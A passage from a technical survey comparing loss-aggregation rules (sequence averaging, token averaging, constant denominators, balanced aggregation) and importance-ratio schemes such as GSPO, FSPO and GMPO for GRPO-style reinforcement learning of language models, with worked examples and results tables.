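In a chapter on loss aggregation, Verma wrongly blames token averaging for the bias that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove, and recommends sequence averaging when responses lengthen without a gain in accuracy. Verma attributes the bias to long wrong answers, whose penalty is spread thinly over many tokens. The table for the group of four shows that this happens under sequence averaging, where each token of the 800-token wrong response has a weight of 0.00031. Under token averaging, a token's weight does not depend on the length of its own response relative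 to the others in the group. Switching to sequence averaging would therefore introduce the bias that Verma wants to remove. An earlier chapter of the same book correctly describes the diluted penalty as a flaw in GRPO that Dr. GRPO fixes.

Sequence averaging can still be the right choice for someone with a different goal. *EviRover* (2026), on training agents for visual perception, calls token averaging length-biased because it gives long trajectories more influence than short ones. Its analysis writes the sequence-averaged gradient as

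$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{seq}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \bar g_i,$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the mean score function of the tokens in trajectory $i$. If $\bar g_i$ is the unit of influence, only sequence averaging gives every trajectory an equal share. The policy gradient uses the total, $\sum_t g_{i,t}$, and in that unit the plain sum gives every response an equal share. Both sides want to weight responses equally, and they disagree about what a response contributes.

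| Goal | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Constant denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the gradient of expected reward | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Give every token in a batch the same weight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give every response the same total token weight | Yes | No | No |

A developer who wants the policy to earn as much reward as possible has a clear reason to prefer the first goal. The argument for the third is about noise. *EviRover* points out that a few very long trajectories can dominate an update. In the group of four, the shares under token averaging are 6%, 19%, 25% and 50%. By a standard formula, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, this is equivalent to averaging over 2.8 responses instead of 4. *EviRover* also objects that token averaging unbalances the positive and negative advantages, which GRPO had centered on zero. Here, wrong responses hold three quarters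 of the weight. (The next section covers balanced aggregation, which addresses this imbalance.)

Neither effect makes the sum a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, but both can make a single estimate noisier. Accepting some bias to reduce noise is often sensible in reinforcement learning, particularly when an agent's trajectories vary greatly in length, but the resulting objective penalizes wrong answers less when they are longer.

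### How close token averaging comes to the sum

Token averaging keeps the plain sum's proportions within a batch, as the earlier comparison of the rules showed. For $B$ responses with a mean length of $\bar\ell$,

$$L_{\text{tok}} = \frac{B}{\sum_{i=1}^{B}|y_i|}\, L_{\text{sum}} = \frac{L_{\text{sum}}}{\bar\ell}.$$

The factor $1/\bar\ell$ varies from batch to batch with the lengths that the policy samples. If the mean length grows from 400 to 4,000 tokens during training, each token's weight falls by a factor of ten, which acts like a lower learning rate. The Adam optimizer offsets most of this change if it is gradual, but it doesn't offset differences between batches.

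The shared factor also leaves a slight length bias, because a long response increases the denominator that applies to its own tokens. The table compares a token's weight in a 100-token response with its weight in an 800-token response, assuming the other responses average 400 tokens.

| Responses averaged together | Denominator with 100 tokens | Denominator with 800 tokens | Ratio of token weights |
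|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 800 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 6,100 | 6,800 | 1.11 |
| 512 | 204,500 | 205,200 | 1.003 |

Token averaging is the same as sequence averaging when a batch has one response, and almost the same as dividing by a constant when it has hundreds. The printed formula in *DAPO* counts tokens within one group, and its experiments used groups of 16, so the formula keeps a small bias. It also gives each prompt equal weight, so tokens count for less in groups with long responses. Counting tokens over the whole batch removes this difference between prompts and nearly all of the remaining bias.

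Dividing by a constant avoids both problems, but the constant's value still affects the scale of the gradient. If the constant is a generation limit of 20,480 and responses average 400 tokens, the gradient is about 50 times smaller than under token averaging, not counting any change to the advantages. Adam offsets most of this difference too, but the gradient-clipping threshold would need a new value.

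### Option names in verl and TRL

verl and TRL name the same averaging rules differently. The option names for verl's `loss_agg_mode` setting describe the order of operations, while most of those for TRL's `loss_type` come from papers.

| Rule | verl | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | `seq-mean-token-mean` | `grpo` |
| Token averaging | `token-mean` | `dapo` or `bnpo` |
| Constant denominator | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | `dr_grpo` |
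| Plain sum, averaged over responses | `seq-mean-token-sum` | – |

Swift, another training library, uses TRL's four names, and its *Loss Types* documentation gives the formula for each. `dr_grpo` changes only the denominator. To reproduce Dr. GRPO in full, a developer must also turn off division by the standard deviation, through `scale_rewards` in TRL or `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` in verl. Likewise, `dapo` selects token averaging but none of the other techniques in the DAPO recipe.

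`dapo` and `bnpo` differ when training runs on several processors. In Swift's formulas, `dapo` divides by the total number of tokens across all processors, while `bnpo` divides by the number on each. Suppose one processor holds the two correct responses from the example, with 400 tokens in total, and another holds the two wrong ones, with 1,200. If the software then averages the two gradients, `bnpo` gives each correct token a weight of 0.00125 and each wrong token 0.00042. The correct and wrong responses therefore have equal total weight, whereas under `dapo` the wrong ones have three quarters of the total. Under `bnpo`, assigning responses to processors differently can change the weights even if the responses, rewards and settings stay the same.

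## Experiments comparing the averaging rules

In large batches, token averaging and the constant denominator differ by little more than a scale factor, so the choice between either of them and sequence averaging matters most. Several research groups have compared the rules while keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed, and some have proposed intermediate rules. Most groups report a single training run per setting.

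### Balancing correct and wrong responses

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to token averaging because it gives wrong responses more total weight than correct ones when the wrong ones are longer. Take a group of $G$ responses, of which $k$ are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for correct responses and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for wrong ones. Let $\bar\ell_+$ and $\bar\ell_-$ be the mean lengths of the two kinds, $N$ the number of tokens in the group, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ the average token terms with the advantage factored out. The correct side has $k\bar\ell_+$ tokens, so its terms add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar\ell_+\bar\delta_+$. The wrong side has the same square root, and the token-averaged objective is

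$$J_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\big(\bar\ell_+\bar\delta_+ - \bar\ell_-\bar\delta_-\big).$$

Huang and colleagues call the two length factors sign-length coupling. Sequence averaging removes them, but it also gives the tokens of long responses less weight than those of short ones on the same side. Balanced aggregation averages over tokens within each side and then weights the two sides by their numbers of responses:

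$$L_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} + \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i \in -}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}.$$

In the earlier group of four responses, 400 tokens belong to correct responses and 1,200 to wrong ones. The table shows the weight that multiplies the advantage at each token.

| Response | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced aggregation |
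|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.0025 | 0.000625 | 0.00125 |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.00083 | 0.000625 | 0.00125 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | 0.00063 | 0.000625 | 0.00042 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | 0.00031 | 0.000625 | 0.00042 |
| Share of all weight on wrong responses | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The coupling is not a bias relative to expected reward. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Summing the score functions over correct responses gives, in expectation, $\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta p$. Over wrong responses it gives $\nabla_\theta(1-p) = -\nabla_\theta p$. If every correct token has the coefficient $a$ and every wrong token has $-b$, the expected update is

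$$a\,\nabla_\theta p + b\,\nabla_\theta p = (a+b)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

Token averaging and balanced aggregation both use one coefficient per side, so in large groups both move the policy toward a higher success rate on the prompt. They differ only in the size and noise of each prompt's update. Sequence averaging uses different coefficients within a side, which can change the update's direction. This argument applies only when rewards take two values. With partial credit, rebalancing the sides can also change the direction.

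As evidence of the imbalance, Huang and colleagues show that the loss stayed far above zero under token averaging and close to zero under the other two rules. But this difference follows from the response lengths alone. On fresh samples each token term equals minus the advantage, so the token-averaged loss for the group of four is $(1{,}200 - 400)/1{,}600 = 0.5$, and the other two losses are zero. A positive loss means that the wrong responses are longer, and it doesn't measure how good the gradient is.

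Balanced aggregation gives correct and wrong responses equal total weight, but their weights still differ at individual positions. At position 50, where all four responses have a token, the signed weights cancel under token averaging, while under balanced aggregation the two correct tokens outweigh the two wrong ones three to one. Part of the extra weight that token averaging puts on wrong responses comes from positions 301 to 800, where only wrong responses have tokens.

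### Results for balanced aggregation

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with responses of up to 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with up to 8,192, each on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. Every run lasted 500 steps with 128 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, five on mathematics or other difficult reasoning and one on coding. "Best of 8" counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

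| Model and data | Rule | Peak accuracy | Peak best of 8 | Final accuracy | Final best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | Sequence | 35.78 | 48.21 | 34.46 | 45.98 |
| | Token | 35.95 | 48.69 | 33.64 | 44.34 |
| | Balanced | 36.34 | 48.96 | 34.24 | 46.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | Sequence | 49.47 | 59.90 | 44.81 | 55.22 |
| | Token | 48.76 | 60.58 | 43.60 | 56.08 |
| | Balanced | 49.28 | 60.86 | 46.95 | 58.61 |
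| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | Sequence | 34.05 | 46.97 | 31.72 | 43.60 |
| | Token | 35.39 | 47.68 | 32.92 | 45.27 |
| | Balanced | 34.23 | 47.50 | 33.19 | 44.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | Sequence | 48.12 | 59.50 | 46.14 | 57.30 |
| | Token | 48.42 | 60.53 | 43.49 | 55.57 |
| | Balanced | 48.79 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 55.50 |

Balanced aggregation is best in 10 of the 16 comparisons, and each of the other rules is best in three. It loses most clearly in peak accuracy on Polaris with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it reached 34.23% and token averaging reached 35.39%. Averaged over the four settings, its peak accuracy is practically the same as token averaging's. Its final accuracy is 1.8 points higher than token averaging's and 0.9 points higher than sequence averaging's, because its accuracy fell less toward the end of training.

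Its final accuracy is 2.1 points higher than that of the better standard rule in one setting, higher by 0.3 points or less in two others, and 0.2 points lower in the fourth. These results make a reasonable case for using it by default, since nobody knows in advance which of the two standard rules will do better. They are not strong evidence that it is more accurate, because accuracy within a single run fell by up to five points between the peak and the last step.

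Huang and colleagues also propose that, of the two standard rules, token averaging should do better when response lengths vary widely, and sequence averaging when wrong responses are much longer than correct ones. They found widely varying lengths in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and much longer wrong responses in Qwen3-1.7B. In average accuracy, token averaging scored higher in three of four comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and sequence averaging in three of four on Qwen3-1.7B. In best-of-eight scores, however, token averaging was ahead in three of four on both models. The models also had different length limits, so these runs support their proposal only weakly.

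### Fixed and learned length weights

The argument for sequence averaging is based on gradient noise, which He, Luo and colleagues (2025) quantify in *ΔL Normalization*. They assume that the token terms of a response vary independently, so the variance of its summed gradient grows in proportion to its length. To check this, they sampled 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to one mathematics question and compared each response's gradient with the average of all 128. The squared distance from the average grew roughly in proportion to response length.

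They then divide the standard deviation of the combined gradient by the size of its mean. Up to a shared constant, this relative noise is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i |y_i|}}{G} \;\;\text{(token averaging, constant denominator)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/|y_i|}} \;\;\text{(sequence averaging)}.$$

For the group of four the values are 10 and 7.7. By the same method, balanced aggregation comes to 8.7.

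He and colleagues look for weights that minimize the noise without biasing the gradient. Their answer multiplies the summed gradient of response $i$ by

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{|y_i|^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} |y_j|^{-\alpha}},$$

where $M$ is the maximum length. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the constant denominator, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the least noise.

At $\alpha = 1$, however, these weights are GRPO's multiplied by the same factor for every response in the group, which is the harmonic mean of the response lengths divided by $M$. With $M = 1{,}000$, that factor is 0.23 in the group of four. A token in the 100-token correct response still has eight times the weight of a token in the 800-token wrong one, so the method keeps sequence averaging's preference for short correct responses and long wrong ones.

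It is unbiased only if responses of every length have the same expected gradient, which is false whenever length is related to reward. The bias it does remove is in the scale of the updates. Sequence-averaged updates shrink as responses grow during training, while the $x_i$ always sum to $1/M$.

The experiments test Qwen2.5 models on the arithmetic game Countdown and on mathematics problems. The four existing options include Dr. GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation. Each score is the best average accuracy reached during training.

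| Task, model and length limit | Sequence | Token | Constant | Constant, no standard deviation | ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B, 3,072 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| Countdown, 3B, 8,192 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 89.8 |
| Countdown, 7B, 3,072 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 3,072 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 8,192 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
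| Mathematics, 7B, 3,072 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |

Sequence averaging beat token averaging and the constant denominator in all three Countdown settings. In mathematics, the four existing options stayed within about a point of one another. He et al. attribute the difference to Countdown responses that ran past the length limit and dominated the gradient. Under token averaging and the constant denominator, the policy's entropy tended to spike during Countdown training, often as accuracy dropped.

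Dr. GRPO combines two changes: it uses a constant denominator and drops the standard deviation. Both Dr. GRPO columns use the constant denominator, so comparing them isolates the effect of dropping the standard deviation, which raised accuracy in four settings and lowered it in two. These accuracy scores do not test the main claim for Dr. GRPO, which concerned its effect on the length of wrong answers.

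ΔL has the highest score in five of six rows, but its $\alpha$ was chosen with the help of the same benchmarks: 1 for Countdown and 0.75 for mathematics. With $\alpha = 1$, the 3B mathematics score drops to 50.6, just below sequence averaging. With 0.75, the 7B Countdown score drops to 79.7, below three of the four alternatives. Discarding groups with uniform rewards, as DAPO does, had a larger effect than any of these weights, raising the 3B Countdown score from 84.7 to 91.3.

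Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, let training choose the length preference. They convert each length to $h_i = 1 + z_i/9$, where $z_i$ is its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. They then multiply the token-averaged terms of response $i$ by

$$f_i = G \cdot \frac{e^{h_i^{\lambda}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{h_j^{\lambda}}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the starting value, this is plain token averaging. A positive $\lambda$ gives long responses more weight, and a negative one gives them less. The weights differ little unless $\lambda$ becomes large. In the group of four, $\lambda = 1$ gives each token of the 800-token response 1.36 times the weight of a token in the 100-token response, while sequence averaging gives it one eighth of that token's weight.

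Gradient descent adjusts $\lambda$ using the policy's own loss, which is a questionable signal. On fresh samples, each response contributes the negative of its length times its advantage to that loss. Moving weight from wrong responses to correct ones therefore lowers the loss without improving the policy. If wrong responses are longer, as in the group of four, $\lambda$ moves below zero and the penalty on long wrong responses weakens.

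Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models for 160 steps on about 8,500 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.8 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 51.9 | 53.5 |

The learned weights scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than the better standard rule, while the standard rules differed from each other by at most 0.6. Response lengths hardly differed either. On the 3B model, responses settled at 680–700 tokens with sequence averaging and 660–690 with the other two.

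### Pairs of equal length

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, introduce EqLen, which changes the samples instead of the denominator. It generates two responses side by side. When one ends, EqLen cuts the other at the same position and stores the two segments as a pair. It then starts two new continuations from the unfinished response and repeats the process, which yields about six pairs on average. Only the newly generated part of each segment enters the gradient. A finished segment's reward depends on its answer, and an unfinished segment gets the best reward that any of its continuations earns.

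Every averaging rule gives the two segments in a pair the same weight, so length no longer affects the comparison between stopping and continuing. The loss still divides by segment length, which gives tokens in short pairs more weight than tokens in long ones.

The experiments compare whole methods, running each with five random seeds and the same number of GPU-hours. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics competitions with 95% confidence intervals. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token.

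| Method | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-Next, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-Next, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.8 ± 1.0 | 54.6 ± 1.1 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 74.8 ± 1.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 77.4 ± 0.9 | 56.1 ± 1.0 | 89.1 ± 1.2 | 76.2 ± 1.1 |
| DAPO | 78.2 ± 1.0 | 57.8 ± 1.1 | 89.5 ± 1.3 | 76.8 ± 1.2 |
| EqLen, one pair per question | 77.5 ± 0.8 | 57.6 ± 1.3 | – | – |
| EqLen, full method | 84.2 ± 1.0 | 64.0 ± 1.0 | 92.6 ± 1.1 | 82.8 ± 0.9 |

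EqLen beats every alternative by a wide margin, including LUSPO, a length-corrected method covered in the next section. With one equal-length pair per question, its accuracy on AIME 2025 is 77.5%, almost the same as Dr. GRPO's, so equal length does not explain the lead. The rest of the gain comes from continuing the unfinished responses, which produced about six times as many useful training samples in 48 GPU-hours and gave partial solutions their own rewards.

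Scoring an unfinished segment by the best reward among its continuations may also introduce a new length bias. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time and an unfinished segment leads to five independent attempts. The unfinished segment then has a 97% chance of a reward, while a segment that has already ended has a 50% chance, so training would favor continuing. Using the mean reward of the continuations instead lowered AIME accuracy to 80.6%. Comparing response lengths under the two scoring rules would show whether the best-reward rule makes answers longer.

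Of the three older methods, GRPO scored lowest and DAPO highest in all four columns and on a coding benchmark. DAPO's lead over GRPO is clearly larger than the variation between seeds on Qwen3-32B, but the intervals overlap on Qwen3-Next. DAPO and Dr. GRPO both change more than the averaging rule, so averaging alone may not account for the order.

### Starting models, larger runs and crowded images

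Whether the averaging rule matters can depend on the starting model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, tested common reinforcement-learning techniques separately on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used the base version of each model and an aligned version that had already had further training. Responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and the evaluation used six mathematics benchmarks. Token averaging was more effective than sequence averaging on the base models but brought little improvement on the aligned ones. Training raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about two points, so they had little to gain from any rule.

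Liu and colleagues also combined token averaging with advantages computed from the group mean and the batch standard deviation, and reported better results than GRPO and DAPO. Because the recipe changes two things at once, this result adds little to the separate test of averaging.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems throughout training and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve has separate parameters for the level at which accuracy would eventually flatten out and how fast it gets there, which guards against picking a rule that only learns faster at first. They compared design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model in runs that began at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

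*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compares sequence averaging, token averaging within each prompt's group, and token averaging over the whole batch. Averaging within each group had the highest estimated performance ceiling, and the paper's final recipe, which was run for 100,000 GPU-hours, uses it. The paper nevertheless lists aggregation among the choices that mainly affect learning speed and barely move the ceiling. For comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

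Averaging within groups gives every prompt the same total token weight, even if one prompt's responses are ten times as long as another's. The winning rule therefore reduces the influence of prompts with long responses, so it does not follow the gradient of average reward over prompts. Khatri and colleagues also forced the model to stop reasoning after about 12,000 tokens, which limits the length differences that any averaging rule can act on.

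*Falcon Perception-HD* tests the averaging rules outside reasoning and attributes short lists of objects to sequence averaging. It trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model with sequence averaging and with the constant denominator, scaling advantages by the standard deviation in both cases. The table gives F1, a score that penalizes both missed and spurious objects.

| Objects in the image | Before reinforcement learning | Sequence averaging | Constant denominator |
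|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| 100–200 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| 200–300 | 67.4 | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| Over 300 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 69.8 |

The constant denominator scores much higher on the most crowded images, as the developers expected, but sequence averaging leads on all the others, including by 4.2 points on images with 200 to 300 objects. A bias toward short outputs should have hurt sequence averaging on those images too. The comparison does not include the number of objects each model listed, so the claim that sequence averaging leads models to list fewer objects is still inferred from the loss.

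The released model also used the constant denominator. It scored 79.5 with 200 to 300 objects and 77.3 with more than 300, which is 5.0 and 7.5 points higher than the comparison run with the same rule. Other settings may have differed between the two runs, but because the gaps are this large, it is risky to attribute an 8.6-point difference to the averaging rule.

### The size of the differences

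The table lists the comparisons in which only the choice between token and sequence averaging changes. It uses peak accuracy for the first two sources and the reported benchmark average for the third. A positive number means token averaging scored higher.

| Source | Setting | Token minus sequence averaging, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k and Polaris | +0.2, +1.3 |
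| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k and Polaris | −0.7, +0.3 |
| He and colleagues | Countdown, three settings | −1.1, −3.3, −2.3 |
| He and colleagues | Mathematics, three settings | −0.4, −0.2, +0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, three model sizes | +0.6, −0.2, +0.1 |

Token averaging is ahead in six of the thirteen comparisons and sequence averaging in seven. Outside Countdown, no gap exceeds 1.3 points. Sequence averaging has a somewhat better record on final accuracy in the runs by Huang and colleagues, where it finished ahead in three of four settings, by up to 2.7 points.

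The five-seed experiments by Ding and colleagues give a rough estimate of the noise. An interval of ±1.0 around the mean of five runs implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for single runs. Two runs with the same rule would then often differ by one or two points, and only a gap of about three would be unusual. An average over several benchmarks should vary less than a score on one 30-problem competition, but most gaps in the table are still too small to separate from chance.

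The exception is Countdown, where sequence averaging won in all three settings and many responses hit the length limit. When long responses are mostly failures that hit the limit, the lower noise of sequence averaging seems to outweigh its bias. The best evidence for token averaging comes from the Qwen3 base models, and the best evidence for the constant denominator comes from images with more than 300 objects. At the noise level above, establishing a one-point difference in ordinary mathematics training would take about ten runs with each rule.

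## Importance ratios for tokens and for whole responses

The analysis of averaging rules assumed that the current policy had just generated every response in the batch. That assumption fails in most training runs. Generating long responses is slow, so developers sample a large batch, split it into mini-batches and take a gradient step on each. By the eighth mini-batch, the policy has changed seven times since it generated the text. Even fresh samples don't exactly match the current policy, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different token probabilities.

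Importance ratios correct for the mismatch. If an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the responses, then for any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[W(y)\, f(y)], \qquad W(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the old policy gave a correct and a wrong response probability 0.5 each, and the current policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, samples from the old policy have an average reward of 0.5. Multiplying each reward by its importance ratio, 1.6 for the correct response and 0.4 for the wrong one, changes the average to 0.8, the current policy's success rate.

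PPO and GRPO apply a ratio to each token, $u_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and clip it. For example, a token in a correct response has probability 0.10 at sampling, and the clipping limit is $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once training has raised the probability to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3 and the token gets no further gradient from this batch. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.07, the token keeps its gradient, with weight 0.7, because the update would raise the probability back toward 0.10. In a wrong response, the token keeps its gradient at 0.13 and loses it at 0.07. Clipping removes terms without correcting them, and it limits how far one batch can move the policy.

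### The product over a response

The exact ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios, $W(y) = \prod_t u_t$. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if each token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if each has become 1% less likely. A single response could therefore outweigh the rest of the batch or contribute almost nothing to it.

Real token ratios fall on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel and the product usually moves less. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured $\log W$ on about 217,000 responses during training and found a standard deviation of roughly $0.03\sqrt{|y|}$. One standard deviation multiplies or divides $W$ by 2.6 at 1,000 tokens and by 20 at 10,000.

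The variance of $W$ grows much faster. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if token ratios are independent and each has variance $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = (1 + \delta)^{|y|} - 1.$$

With the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, $\delta$ is about 0.0009, and the variance is 1.5 for responses of 1,000 tokens and about 8,000 for responses of 10,000 tokens. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the number of samples by $1 + \mathrm{Var}(W)$, so a thousand stale responses of 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 410 fresh ones. At 10,000 tokens, about 8,000 stale responses would be needed to match one fresh one.

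The table shows the main alternatives for a 1,000-token response in which every token ratio is 1.01.

| Ratio | Value at token 100 | Value at token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratio (PPO, GRPO) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Product up to the token | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| Product over the whole response | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Geometric mean over the response (GSPO) | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The token ratio does not account for changes in how likely the policy is to reach the prefix. Zhang and colleagues prove that the product of the ratios up to that token corrects for this exactly. The ratios of later tokens average to 1, so including them only adds noise.

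Their proof requires an advantage that depends only on the text up to that token, whereas GRPO and its relatives give every token the advantage of the whole response. When the reward is for the whole response, only the full product of its token ratios is exact. Mao and colleagues explain why this matters with two responses that share an opening, one correct and one wrong. In the earlier example's numbers, each had probability 0.5 at sampling, and the correct one now has 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2. Their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. On the shared opening, both responses have the same token ratios and the same products up to each token, so their terms cancel. The full products, 1.6 and 0.4, leave a net push toward the opening, which now leads to the right answer more often.

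### The length factor in GSPO

The Qwen team at Alibaba introduced GSPO in July 2025. As Lambert explains, the idea is to correct at the level at which the reward arrives, with one ratio per response. To keep that ratio in a manageable range, GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = W(y_i)^{1/|y_i|}, \qquad J_{\text{GSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(s_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big).$$

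This objective contains no visible average over tokens, but differentiating it produces one. Since $\nabla_\theta s_i = s_i \nabla_\theta \log s_i$, the gradient without clipping is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{GSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i A_i\, \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} g_{i,t}.$$

On fresh samples every $s_i$ is 1, so this gradient equals GRPO's sequence-averaged gradient. It therefore has the same bias toward short correct responses and long wrong ones, relative to expected reward. The gradient of the unnormalized product is $W \sum_t g_t$, which has no length factor.

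The exponent also removes most of the correction. In *VESPO*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that responses with the same per-token statistics get the same weight whatever their length. If every token ratio is 1.001, the exact ratio is 2.7 for a 1,000-token response and 148 for a 5,000-token one, but GSPO uses 1.001 for both. With weights this close to 1, GSPO works mainly by choosing which responses to drop. Experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) support this view. Removing GSPO's importance weights while keeping its clipping gave reward curves that mostly overlapped with the originals.

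### Clipping a token or a whole response

GRPO clips individual tokens and still learns from the rest of the response, whereas GSPO clips whole responses, including tokens whose probabilities have barely changed. Qwen reports that GSPO clipped a fraction of tokens about 100 times that of GRPO and still learned faster, and concludes that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. A stricter limit on stale data could also explain the result.

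A response's chance of falling outside the clipping range depends on its length. The table applies the normal approximation of Mao and colleagues, with a standard deviation of $0.03\sqrt{|y|}$, to three ranges for $\log W$ based on the settings in their experiments. The rates count deviations both above and below the range. Actual clipping is less frequent because it affects only responses whose probability has moved in the direction their advantage favors.

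| Response length | Fixed range, ±0.51 | GSPO, ±0.0004 per token | Square-root range, $\pm 0.03\sqrt{\lvert y\rvert}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 89% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 67% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 18% | 32% |

A fixed range on the full product mostly drops long responses, while GSPO mostly drops short ones. Mao and colleagues propose the square-root range, which treats all lengths alike. Their method, FSPO, keeps the full product as the weight.

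On Qwen3-8B-Base, FSPO's best average over three mathematics benchmarks was 49.8, compared with 47.8 for the fixed range, 47.7 for GRPO and 47.0 for GSPO. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the fixed range peaked slightly higher than FSPO, at 29.4 against 29.2, but finished lower. Under the fixed range, responses eventually became extremely long and full of filler, plausibly because clipping removed the penalty on long wrong answers. Widening the fixed range to allow ratios up to 20 did not help, which suggests that FSPO's benefit does not come only from allowing long responses.

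The experiments used one random seed. The paper also leaves some doubt about how FSPO weighted lengths, because its formula averages over responses but its settings list token averaging.

### Geometric-mean policy optimization

*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GMPO, which uses the same geometric mean as GSPO but clips each token's ratio before taking the mean. Clipping an outlier token therefore removes that token's gradient without removing the whole response's. GMPO allows token ratios between 0.67 and 1.49, a wider range than GRPO usually permits. Without clipping, its gradient has the same factor of one over response length as GSPO's.

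GMPO raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 51.2 to 52.7 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 59.3 to 63.4 on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the first model, GMPO scored 52.6 when it clipped whole responses, 52.3 without clipping, and 52.0 without the exponent $1/|y|$. The 0.7-point drop from removing the exponent is too small to support Zhao and colleagues' claim that it is crucial. They generated one answer per problem, and one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer there raises the average by 0.67 points. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) replaces the fixed choice between GRPO's arithmetic mean and GMPO's geometric mean with an adjustable power mean.

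### Mixture-of-experts models

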